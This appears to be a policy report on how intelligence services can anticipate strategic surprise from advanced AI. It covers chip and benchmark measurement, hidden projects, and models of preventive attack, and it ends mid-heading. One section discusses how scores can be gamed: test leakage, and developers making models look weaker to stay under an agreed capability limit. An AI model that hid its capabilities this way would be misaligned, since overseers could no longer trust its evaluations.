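# Strategic Surprise from Advanced AI: What Intelligence Should Monitor Beyond Rivals' Capabilities

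## What strategic surprise is and how intelligence tries to prevent it

Strategic surprise is an unexpected development that overturns a government's core planning assumptions and forces a major response. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is the usual example. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also qualifies, although it harmed nobody. Many Americans had thought the Soviet Union backward, but it put up the first satellite, and within a year the United States had founded a new agency for advanced military research. Governments keep intelligence services partly to avoid such shocks. They want these services to provide strategic warning, which means telling decision makers about a possible major threat early enough for them to act.

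Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a likely source of such surprises, because the technology changes within months and nobody yet knows how useful it will be in a war. Most published work on the subject is American and concerns China, so its conclusions may not apply to other rivalries.

### What makes a surprise strategic

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution white paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) use historical cases to derive four criteria for strategic surprise. First, it matters who causes the surprise, because a capability that the United States already has can still upset its plans once a rival acquires it. Allies can cause surprise too, as Ukraine did when its resistance to the 2022 Russian invasion astonished European governments that had overlooked eight years of preparation. Second, the person surprised must be a decision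 maker responsible for the policy in question. Specialists may have known all along, as many did when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model in 2025 that shocked Washington. Third, the disruption must be deep in at least one domain. Nuclear weapons meet this test merely by existing, since other states must rearrange their plans and alliances around them. Fourth, the development must warrant a major response, such as new institutions or a large shift of money.

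Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that the criterion of response leaves policymakers some discretion over whether a surprise counts as strategic. Taken literally, the criterion would mean that a government that ignored a developing disaster had suffered no strategic surprise. Analysts therefore have to ask what response a development would justify, regardless of the response it eventually gets. A practical difficulty is that strategic surprises are often not evident when they first occur, as Inboden (2017) pointed out in *Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise*, a memo for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

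Technology can surprise people at several stages. A breakthrough may emerge that few scientists thought possible, as cold fusion would have been had it worked. Such breakthroughs are rare, and early reports of them look much like early reports of mistakes. A technology that everyone expects may arrive early. Somebody may find a new use for a familiar technology, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they used hobbyists' quadcopter drones to spot targets for artillery and drop grenades. The speed at which a technology spreads can also be a surprise. Almost 70 years passed between Edison's light bulb and most American households having electric light, whereas smartphones and AI chatbots spread across the world before anyone had settled the rules for them. Other effects may take even longer to appear. Asbestos worked well as an industrial material but turned out to cause cancer.

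*Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies study of army research, adopts the US Defense Intelligence Agency's shorter list: breakthroughs, the revelation of secret progress, progress that comes faster than expected, and creative use of existing technology. The list leaves out what happens after somebody uses the technology. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greatest risks now lie in unplanned applications and slow, systemic effects. Their stages therefore suit AI better, but they are so broad that it is hard to say what would fall outside them.

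### From a question to a decision

Intelligence work begins when a decision maker, or the service itself, chooses a question that needs an answer, called a requirement. Collectors then gather material openly from newspapers and scientific journals, and secretly from agents and intercepted messages. Analysts interpret the material and issue a warning if they see a possible threat. The decision maker then decides what to do about it. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a short public briefing, ends a step earlier, with the dissemination of the finished report. That is too early for preventing surprise, because a report can reach the right person without affecting what they do.

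A break anywhere in this chain, including at the start, can cause a failure. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US government's National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) notes that the intelligence scholar John Gentry puts joint planning by collectors and policymakers ahead of every other step. Proctor thinks this planning may determine whether anyone recognizes the early, weak signals.

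Analysts look for indicators, which are observable signs that are more likely if a given development is under way than if it is not. Kritz (2024) gives the example of a terrorist group buying the materials for a bomb. Fuel trucks moving toward a border indicate little if the army sends as many every autumn for exercises, so analysts in the Pentagon's warning network start by writing down what normal activity looks like. Even then, one sign is rarely conclusive. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, opens with a planning session at which officers spent more than ninety minutes disputing one another's definitions of an unmistakable sign of war.

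Practitioners do not agree on what "warning" covers. In the most common usage, strategic warning comes before an attack, and tactical warning comes when the attack is imminent or the missiles are already in flight. The division dates from the Cold War fear of a Soviet nuclear strike, and Proctor would drop both terms. A broader sense of strategic warning is more useful for technology, where there may be no attack to warn of. The Department of Defense directive *The Defense Warning Network* (2013) covers technological developments that could influence defense policy, and requires warning with enough time and information for leaders to avoid a surprise or soften it.

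Warning analysts focus more on what is possible than on what is most probable, so if they raise the alarm early they will often be wrong, and leaders may stop listening. But waiting for firm evidence leaves leaders with fewer options. Even a well-timed warning can fail. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly complained, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me," and the political scientist Richard Betts has written about sudden attacks that succeeded despite warning. Most of the writers Proctor surveyed count a warning as successful only if it persuades someone to act. The handbook of the Pentagon's network requires only that it enable a decision, which may be to do nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) questions whether it makes sense to sort warnings into successes and failures at all.

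### Capability and intention

Intelligence officers conventionally treat a threat as capability plus intention. Capability is what a state or an AI system can do, whatever it intends, and intention is what a state's leaders mean to do. Analysts can count missiles or data centers, at least roughly, but leaders' intentions are known to only a few people, if they have formed yet. A 1992 task force for the director of the CIA, which Proctor quotes, observed that intelligence cannot easily anticipate decisions that foreign leaders have not made.

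Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, concluded that it is always safer to plan against an enemy's capabilities than against its intentions. In Korea in November 1950, for example, Allied commanders presumed that China did not intend to enter the war, prepared no defenses against its ability to do so, and came close to disaster. But capability alone is a poor guide, since many states could attack their neighbors and do not. Cynthia Grabo, a US analyst who wrote the standard handbook on warning, thought that warning had failed more often for lack of political perception than for lack of military evidence. She added that nearly all Western nations had at some time badly misjudged other powers' capabilities too. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI, even if capabilities seem easier to judge than intentions.

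### Four causes of surprise

Langan Riekhof and Lin find four conditions that recur in official and academic reviews of past surprises. The simplest is deception. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disguised its buildup as training exercises. American and British officials recognized the deception and said so publicly, but many other governments did not.

Fixed assumptions can do the same damage without an enemy's help. In Vietnam in early 1968, US analysts detected a Communist buildup but did not expect a major offensive during Tet, the lunar new year holiday, so the scale and timing of the attack surprised them. Sometimes leaders are too busy to give warnings enough attention. Experts had warned many times of a global pandemic before COVID-19, but governments occupied with current events set the warnings aside as improbable. Surprise can also result when organizations don't share information.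 Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept American foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing what they had in time.

Only deception requires an opponent who is hiding something. Governments do the rest to themselves, which means that better collection will not necessarily help.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Analysts at the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), then the CIA's analytical branch, had been forecasting the test for almost three years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their successive forecasts.

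| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury remarks that the forecasts grew more precise and less accurate. The July 1948 version, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), went to President Harry Truman. In it, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet test came about ten months before the first date and almost four years before the second. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, but the memo they cite does not support that figure.

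Soviet security had cut off almost all useful scientific information, so ORE reasoned from what a bomb program needs, above all uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain were taking control of supplies elsewhere. ORE based its schedule on the American program. In June 1947 its analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb two years and seven months after starting that reactor. Counting the same interval from June 1947 gave January 1950, which ORE named as the absolute lower limit. This was a form of mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a rival thinks as the analyst does. The estimate did not account for the Soviets' great advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb would work.

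ORE had evidence against its own forecast. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled metallic calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for such quantities of calcium that pure was producing uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They then discounted it because estimated Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size, when they should have used it to test that assumption. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals. British intelligence, which also reasoned mainly from uranium, forecast a bomb by January 1951.

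Distraction played some part. Of about 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with atomic energy, and from 1948 the confrontation over Berlin took up much of its attention. Steury does not blame deception, and rejects the former Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov's suggestion that Moscow had misled the West about its uranium. There is clearer evidence of poor information sharing. A US Air Force plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on September 3, yet an ORE paper of September 20 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive. Truman announced the explosion three days after that paper.

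Officials even disputed whether the Soviet atomic test had been a surprise. Truman said in his statement (Truman Library, 1949) that other nations' eventual development of atomic energy "was to be expected". Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been off by only a few months, but Senator Eugene Millikin called the error a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter was counting from the earliest date the CIA had given for a Soviet bomb, while the critics were counting from the date it had considered most probable. The critics have the better case. Washington had expected a Soviet bomb, but the timing still overturned its plans. The test ended the American nuclear monopoly and helped prompt the development of thermonuclear weapons and NSC 68, the 1950 report that called for massive military spending.

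### Advanced AI and what to monitor

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, using thousands of specialized chips. A single model can then write software, translate documents or work through a long research task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Authors set the threshold differently, so two of them may agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it counts as AGI. The subject is fairly new to defense planners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise* lists the eight domains that the board, a Pentagon advisory body, covered in its 2015 study of strategic surprise. They range from nuclear proliferation to logistics and do not include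 AI.

Much of the evidence about AI is easier to get than evidence about Stalin's bomb was. The Hoover Institution's summary of Langan Riekhof and Lin's paper says that many surprises now come from civilian laboratories and companies, often in public from the start, and that governments struggle to absorb the warnings. Intelligence services can and should measure a rival's models and chips, but they also need to monitor four other things.

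Besides rivals' AI capabilities, intelligence should monitor their perceptions, meaning what their decision makers believe about AI, their own position and others' intentions, whether or not it is true. Leaders who think they are about to lose a race for AGI may act on that belief even if their engineers are level with everyone else's. Intelligence should also monitor the AI tools that leaders and their staffs use to make decisions, because a misleading summary of the evidence can change what a government does even if its aims stay the same. A third subject is military applications, the specific uses of AI that change what armed forces can do, as distinct from a model's general ability. The last is adoption, which means building a technology into forces, procedures, training and command so that it has an effect. A state with the best models may gain little from them if its officers never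 train with them, and a state some way behind may gain a good deal if it adopts its models well.

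## What measuring a rival's AI capabilities shows and misses

A government can estimate a rival's AI capabilities from the resources that go into its models, mainly chips and electricity, or from the finished models' test scores. Chips limit what the rival can build over the next few years, while test scores show what its developers have already built and chosen to release. Almost all published figures compare China with the United States.

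### Chips and data centers

Only a few factories in the world can make good chips for frontier AI, so analysts can estimate a country's supply from production figures and trade records. They can judge the chips' quality from published specifications. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, used public data and company roadmaps to conclude that the leading chips from the American company Nvidia are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. By 2027 they could be 17 times as powerful.

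Chip counts are rougher. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American developer OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million chips working on AI. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (Huxiu, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, over 36 times as much computing power as the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

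A country may also use chips that it does not officially have. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, says that Chinese developers get around US export controls by smuggling chips and remotely using hardware abroad. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, US officials say that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek named its chips in the paper on V3, its earlier model, but not in the report on V4. Developers under export controls have good reason to hide such chips, so chip counts are probably too low for the companies that Washington most wants to measure.

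Data centers are easier to find than chips. A big one draws as much power as a town and needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But the images don't show whether the operator is using the chips inside to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Even an exact count would not reveal what the models can do. Analysts often estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1, but public data allow confident estimates for only some models. The paper adds that developers get more capability from the same amount of computing as algorithms and data improve. Developers can also save computing by distillation, training a model on the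 answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, says that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier partly this way. Anthropic competes with those labs, though the White House has made the same accusation.

### Two measures of usable computing

Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how much AI a country can run and how quickly it can redirect that capacity. The first measure, National Inference Compute, is the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality, counted for example in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The second, Compute Mobilization Latency, is the time between a political decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online.

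In a hypothetical example, State A can produce 10 trillion tokens a day, but its data centers belong to dozens of private companies, and the government would need 90 days to free them from other work and connect them to military networks. State B can produce only 3 trillion tokens a day of the same quality, but can redirect them in 5 days. State A ranks first on National Inference Compute, and State B ranks first on Compute Mobilization Latency. Thirty days into a crisis, State B has produced 75 trillion tokens for national use and State A has produced none. State A's total does not overtake State B's until about day 126, so its larger capacity would help a great deal, but only in a long war.

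Running capacity matters partly because many models can now solve harder problems if they use more computing on each one, so the same model is more capable when a state can supply more computing. Pruet and colleagues give no values for any country. Latency would be hard to estimate before a government tried to mobilize, but analysts could look at emergency laws, contracts with cloud companies and exercises. Nobody yet knows how useful all this computing would be, and Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing would make scientific discoveries decisively faster.

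### Test scores and the gap in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing faulty programs, that testers can use to score any model they can run. Many Chinese developers make this easy by releasing open-weight models, meaning they publish the numerical values that make up the trained model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloads these models from a public website and runs them on its own cloud servers, a kind of access that Cold War analysts never had to a Soviet missile.

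CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from student testing. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values that best fit the scores of many old and new models. It then finds the American model closest in capability to the Chinese one and counts the months since that model's release. V4 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

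By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between those figures and CAISI's estimate. On three sets of math contest problems, V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and does not publish, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

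Results also depend on how testers prompt the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt that the Chinese company Z.ai had supplied for mathematics problems. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. An intelligence service that obtained a rival's model without such instructions could easily underrate it.

Developers' own claims, by contrast, usually overstate what their models can do. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and called it comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But British and American government testers then had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step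 task. K3 reached step 17 on average, whereas the best American models reached 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how K3 was available at the time, and their overall cyber score for it comes from a single benchmark.

Other trackers give the gap as a percentage or in points. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) is from China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Huxiu's figure is from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index.

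| Month in 2026 | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| March | Business Today, from Stanford | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June | ChinaTechNews.com, from Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| July | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| October | China Daily | About 3% |
| December | Huxiu, from Artificial Analysis | 18 points (65 to 47) |

A 3% lead and an eight-month lead can both be accurate measures of the same gap. If two models solve nearly every task in an old benchmark, several months of progress may change the score by only a few percent, while harder tests show a larger difference. Huxiu reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index was only 4 points in January. Artificial Analysis has since raised the weight of unpublished questions to 60%, so some of the increase to 18 points comes from the new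 tests. But in little more than a month before the December reading, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. The gap between released models was therefore probably six to nine months by the end of 2026, and growing.

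The gap also varies by subject. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models from China trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The amount of progress in a month also varies. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, but in capability that lag is about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If progress speeds up, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

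### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in over 120 countries. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that hardly anyone had heard of the company before it wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks.

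Washington had drawn conclusions about AI models from measurements of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a belief there that the United States could "lock in" its lead through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier research. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that DeepSeek overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. The CIA had reasoned similarly from a supposed shortage of Soviet uranium. In both cases it was reasonable to consider the shortage, but analysts or policymakers gave it too much weight.

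Much of the evidence about DeepSeek had been public. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, lists several examples. Chinese media had run glowing profiles of the company since its founding in 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its 1,950-square-meter office. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) toward computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis had published several articles on DeepSeek's capabilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the fall of 2024.

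These signs were weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. Many Chinese startups had admiring press coverage and a large office, and most of them did not go on to match OpenAI. The SemiAnalysis articles were better evidence because they dealt with what DeepSeek could do. DeepSeek had also released V3 in December 2024, with a paper that named the chips, so researchers who read it had a month's notice that the company could build a strong model. R1 came about four months after OpenAI's first public reasoning model, which is at the short end of the range Epoch AI gives but still within it.

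Still, many leading American developers said they were surprised, as did senior officials of the Biden and Trump administrations. The Cipher Brief infers from this that the intelligence agencies had not warned of what DeepSeek had accomplished. That may be true, but officials' surprise is weak evidence for it, since they may have ignored a warning.

### Models that nobody outside can test

CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models in May covered only publicly released ones. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced all of the manuscripts. It had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from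 a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A foreign intelligence service that had tested every publicly available OpenAI model would have underestimated the company's capabilities until OpenAI chose to publish the manuscripts.

Chinese models are easy to measure now because so many of them are open-weight. If a Chinese developer kept its best model for the state, the gap measured from released models would stay the same or widen while the real gap closed. American estimates would then understate China's capabilities, which is a more dangerous error than overstating them.

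AI's contribution to AI research is even harder to observe, although it may be the earliest sign of a sudden jump in capability. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think that developers are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' guesses from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Huxiu reports that Claude's share of leading research and development at Anthropic has risen from less than 1% to 26%, but a secretive rival would be unlikely to publish such a figure.

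Discoveries may be just as hard to see. Pruet and colleagues warn that a small data center could produce advances, including ones with military uses, that an adversary would find "essentially impossible" to observe. Big scientific projects used to need many people and a lot of money, which made them somewhat visible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If AI did most of the work, few scientists would have to stop publishing to keep a project secret.

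### Hidden projects

A state might also try to hide the computing itself. Scher and colleagues list ways to find it, including supply-chain records, public sources, spies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory while intelligence agencies search for anyone who diverts them or makes them in secret. These methods should work best against large projects, because frontier training needs thousands of chips that somebody has to buy, house and power.

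Aarne and Petrie also propose checks on production, and they calculate that these are much more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. If inspectors examine one in every thousand finished chips and a cheat has slipped 1,000 tampered chips into the supply, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 10 tampered chips, it is about 1%.

But both proposals are for states that have agreed to oversight. Without an agreement, the rival does not have to report its chips or admit inspectors, so an intelligence service has to rely on trade data, satellites, intercepted messages and human sources, much as services did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. It would have a fair chance of finding a secret data center for frontier training, but a poor chance of finding a small group running an existing model on a few hundred chips.

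### Scores that developers can game

A measure can also mislead because the people being measured know about it. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models reach the top of the scale and can no longer be told apart by their scores. Questions also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend refreshing the tests, keeping some questions secret, and comparing several imperfect signals instead of trusting one.

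In late November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported their suggested measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. A company could presumably use it to make a model much better at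 its tasks without improving its text prediction, and so stay within the limit.

Companies that want customers or prestige try to look strong on a benchmark, but under an agreed limit they would want to look weak. Analysts therefore need to know what a developer stands to gain from a score before they judge whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

### Whether to track capabilities alone

Despite these gaps, analysts have good reason to concentrate on capabilities, which change slowly and can be counted. A chip factory takes years to build, so a leader can't add one during a crisis. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing are useful for prediction because they follow from the economics of hardware. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that limited access to computing constrains Chinese labs and that their best models trail by "several months or more". Intentions can change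 overnight, and leaders lie about them. A government that follows Handel's advice to plan against capabilities doesn't have to guess its rival's intentions.

This argument is much stronger for chips than for models. Chip supply changes slowly, but the gap on Artificial Analysis's index grew by half in little more than a month, and R1 upset Washington's assumptions within days. Preparing for everything a rival could do is also expensive, and each new general-purpose model adds to the list of possibilities. A government has to decide which ones to spend money on preparing for, so it needs some idea of which the rival would choose.

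The same capability can lead to very different conduct. Washington knew in 1962 that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles. As Langan Riekhof and Lin point out, the surprise was that Moscow dared to send them to Cuba. Open-weight models make the problem plainer, because any government with enough hardware can now download and run the same model. UK AISI and CAISI found that one such model, Kimi K3, completed its attack on the simulated network in one attempt out of ten, against a target with no active defenders. Governments running K3 would get much the same score on that test, so the scores would not help an analyst work out which of them was about to attack a neighbor's networks.

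## What rivals believe about AI and how those beliefs change their behaviour

Leaders decide whether to race, wait or attack based on what they believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND distinguishes the strategic reality of AGI from leaders' perception of it. Leaders who fear that a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm them may bomb the rival's data centers now, even if no AI could ever disarm them. Mueller therefore thinks the actual rate of progress toward AGI matters less to stability than the rate decision makers expect.

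Bombing the data centers would be a preventive attack, one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller's use of the term includes firing missiles at chip factories or power plants, corrupting a model's software, and murdering researchers. States have used or considered most of these methods against rivals' nuclear programs, and Russia, Ukraine and Israel have recently shown that they work against conventional weapons programs too. Leaders who fear a rival's growing strength will launch such an attack only if they also conclude that attacking is better than living with the situation. Japan's leaders reached that conclusion in 1941, and the war they started was a disaster for them. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel much the same.

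### When a state that is behind would attack

A simple calculation shows how much a state's decision to attack a rival's AI program can depend on its beliefs. Suppose the state is behind in AI. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the rival gaining a decisive advantage if it doesn't attack, and *L* its loss if the rival gains that advantage. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds, and *A* the state's loss from attacking, including any retaliation.

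If the state waits, its expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it attacks, it loses *A* for certain and still expects to lose (1 − *s*) × *q* × *L*, because the attack may fail. Attacking is therefore better when *s* × *q* × *L* is greater than *A*.

With the invented values *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *A* = 10, the state attacks if *q* is above 0.2. At *q* = 0.1, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 5 but cause a loss of 10, so the state waits. At *q* = 0.3, it would prevent an expected loss of 15, so the state attacks. The rival's AI can be the same in both cases, so an alarming intelligence report or a boastful speech might be enough to change the decision.

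The other three quantities are also beliefs, and leaders can misjudge any of them. The calculation assumes that the state must choose immediately, but real leaders can wait for better information unless they think time is running out.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before any American firm. Some of the responses they discussed would have helped American AI but could have made a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously participants considered these responses depended on what they believed about first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that goes to whoever reaches a technology first. Because the crisis was invented, the exercise is only weak evidence that real leaders reason this way.

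Pruet and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI might improve, and these differ mainly in *L*. If AI gets better gradually as developers add resources, the state that is behind loses a little each year and has time to respond. If *L* were 15 instead of 100, that state would not attack even if it were certain of the rival's lead, because it could expect to save at most 7.5. If AI improves abruptly, a small lead might become decisive before anyone could respond, and *L* might be 100 or more. Pruet and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a narrow area such as cyberattacks. A frightened observer could easily mistake that one strength for general superiority.

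Nobody knows whether a state that falls behind in AI would have time to respond, so leaders will act on what they believe. A state that thinks it has time is less likely to attack, even if it is wrong. The leading state has good reason to keep its lead either way, since AI is useful for much besides defense. It is unlikely to slow down just to calm its rival.

A comparison with nuclear weapons shows why some writers expect an AGI race to be less stable than the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large a prize would justify a nuclear first strike. The threshold is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the destruction if that fails, and *I* is the initial cost. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, a state needs a prize worth 1,020 if its chance of success is one in two, and 9,100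 if it is one in ten. A second-strike force (nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and retaliate) keeps π close to zero, so no realistic prize is large enough.

*Strategic Preemption* finds no such safeguard in an AGI race because it assumes that whichever side gets AGI will dominate the other in every domain. That is a very strong assumption, and the political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. But a government that shared the paper's assumption would have little reason to wait.

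### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into denial, punishment and reassurance, each of which changes a different part of the potential attacker's calculation.

Denial lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. A government can hide its data centers, defend them, make them harder to damage, or build enough spare capacity to withstand losing a few. It bears most of the cost up front, and an attacker can still look for whatever is unprotected. Mueller also counts striking the attacker's weapons first as a form of denial, though between China and the United States that could start a major war.

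The threat of retaliation discourages attacks. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and large conventional forces, which probably rule out a big missile attack by either on the other's AI industry. But neither would likely use those forces over a few corrupted training runs, and the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI program in return may not deter it either. A state that is losing the race might be glad to see both countries' programs damaged, which Mueller likens to trading a rook for a queen.

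Reassurance makes a state less afraid to leave its rival alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not trample them even if AI gave it the power to do so. They would not have to trust it completely, because a little more confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking. Reassurance is difficult because reputations change slowly and a government that means well today may be replaced by one that doesn't.

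The table shows what each approach does to the belief at which the state in the example attacks.

| Situation | *s* | *L* | *A* | Attacks if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Denial halves the chance of success | 0.25 | 100 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Punishment doubles the cost | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Reassurance halves the feared loss | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 0.4 |
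| Cheap sabotage that rarely works | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gradual progress in AI | 0.5 | 15 | 10 | Never attacks |

Cheap sabotage succeeds only one time in twenty, but its low cost makes the state as willing to try it as the full attack. Mueller makes the same point about attacks on AI, some of which would need very little money and put no soldiers at risk.

The three approaches can also conflict. A government can't fully protect its data centers while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it gives the rival more to attack with. Being able to trace covert attacks to their source has no such drawback, and Mueller considers it plainly desirable.

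### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

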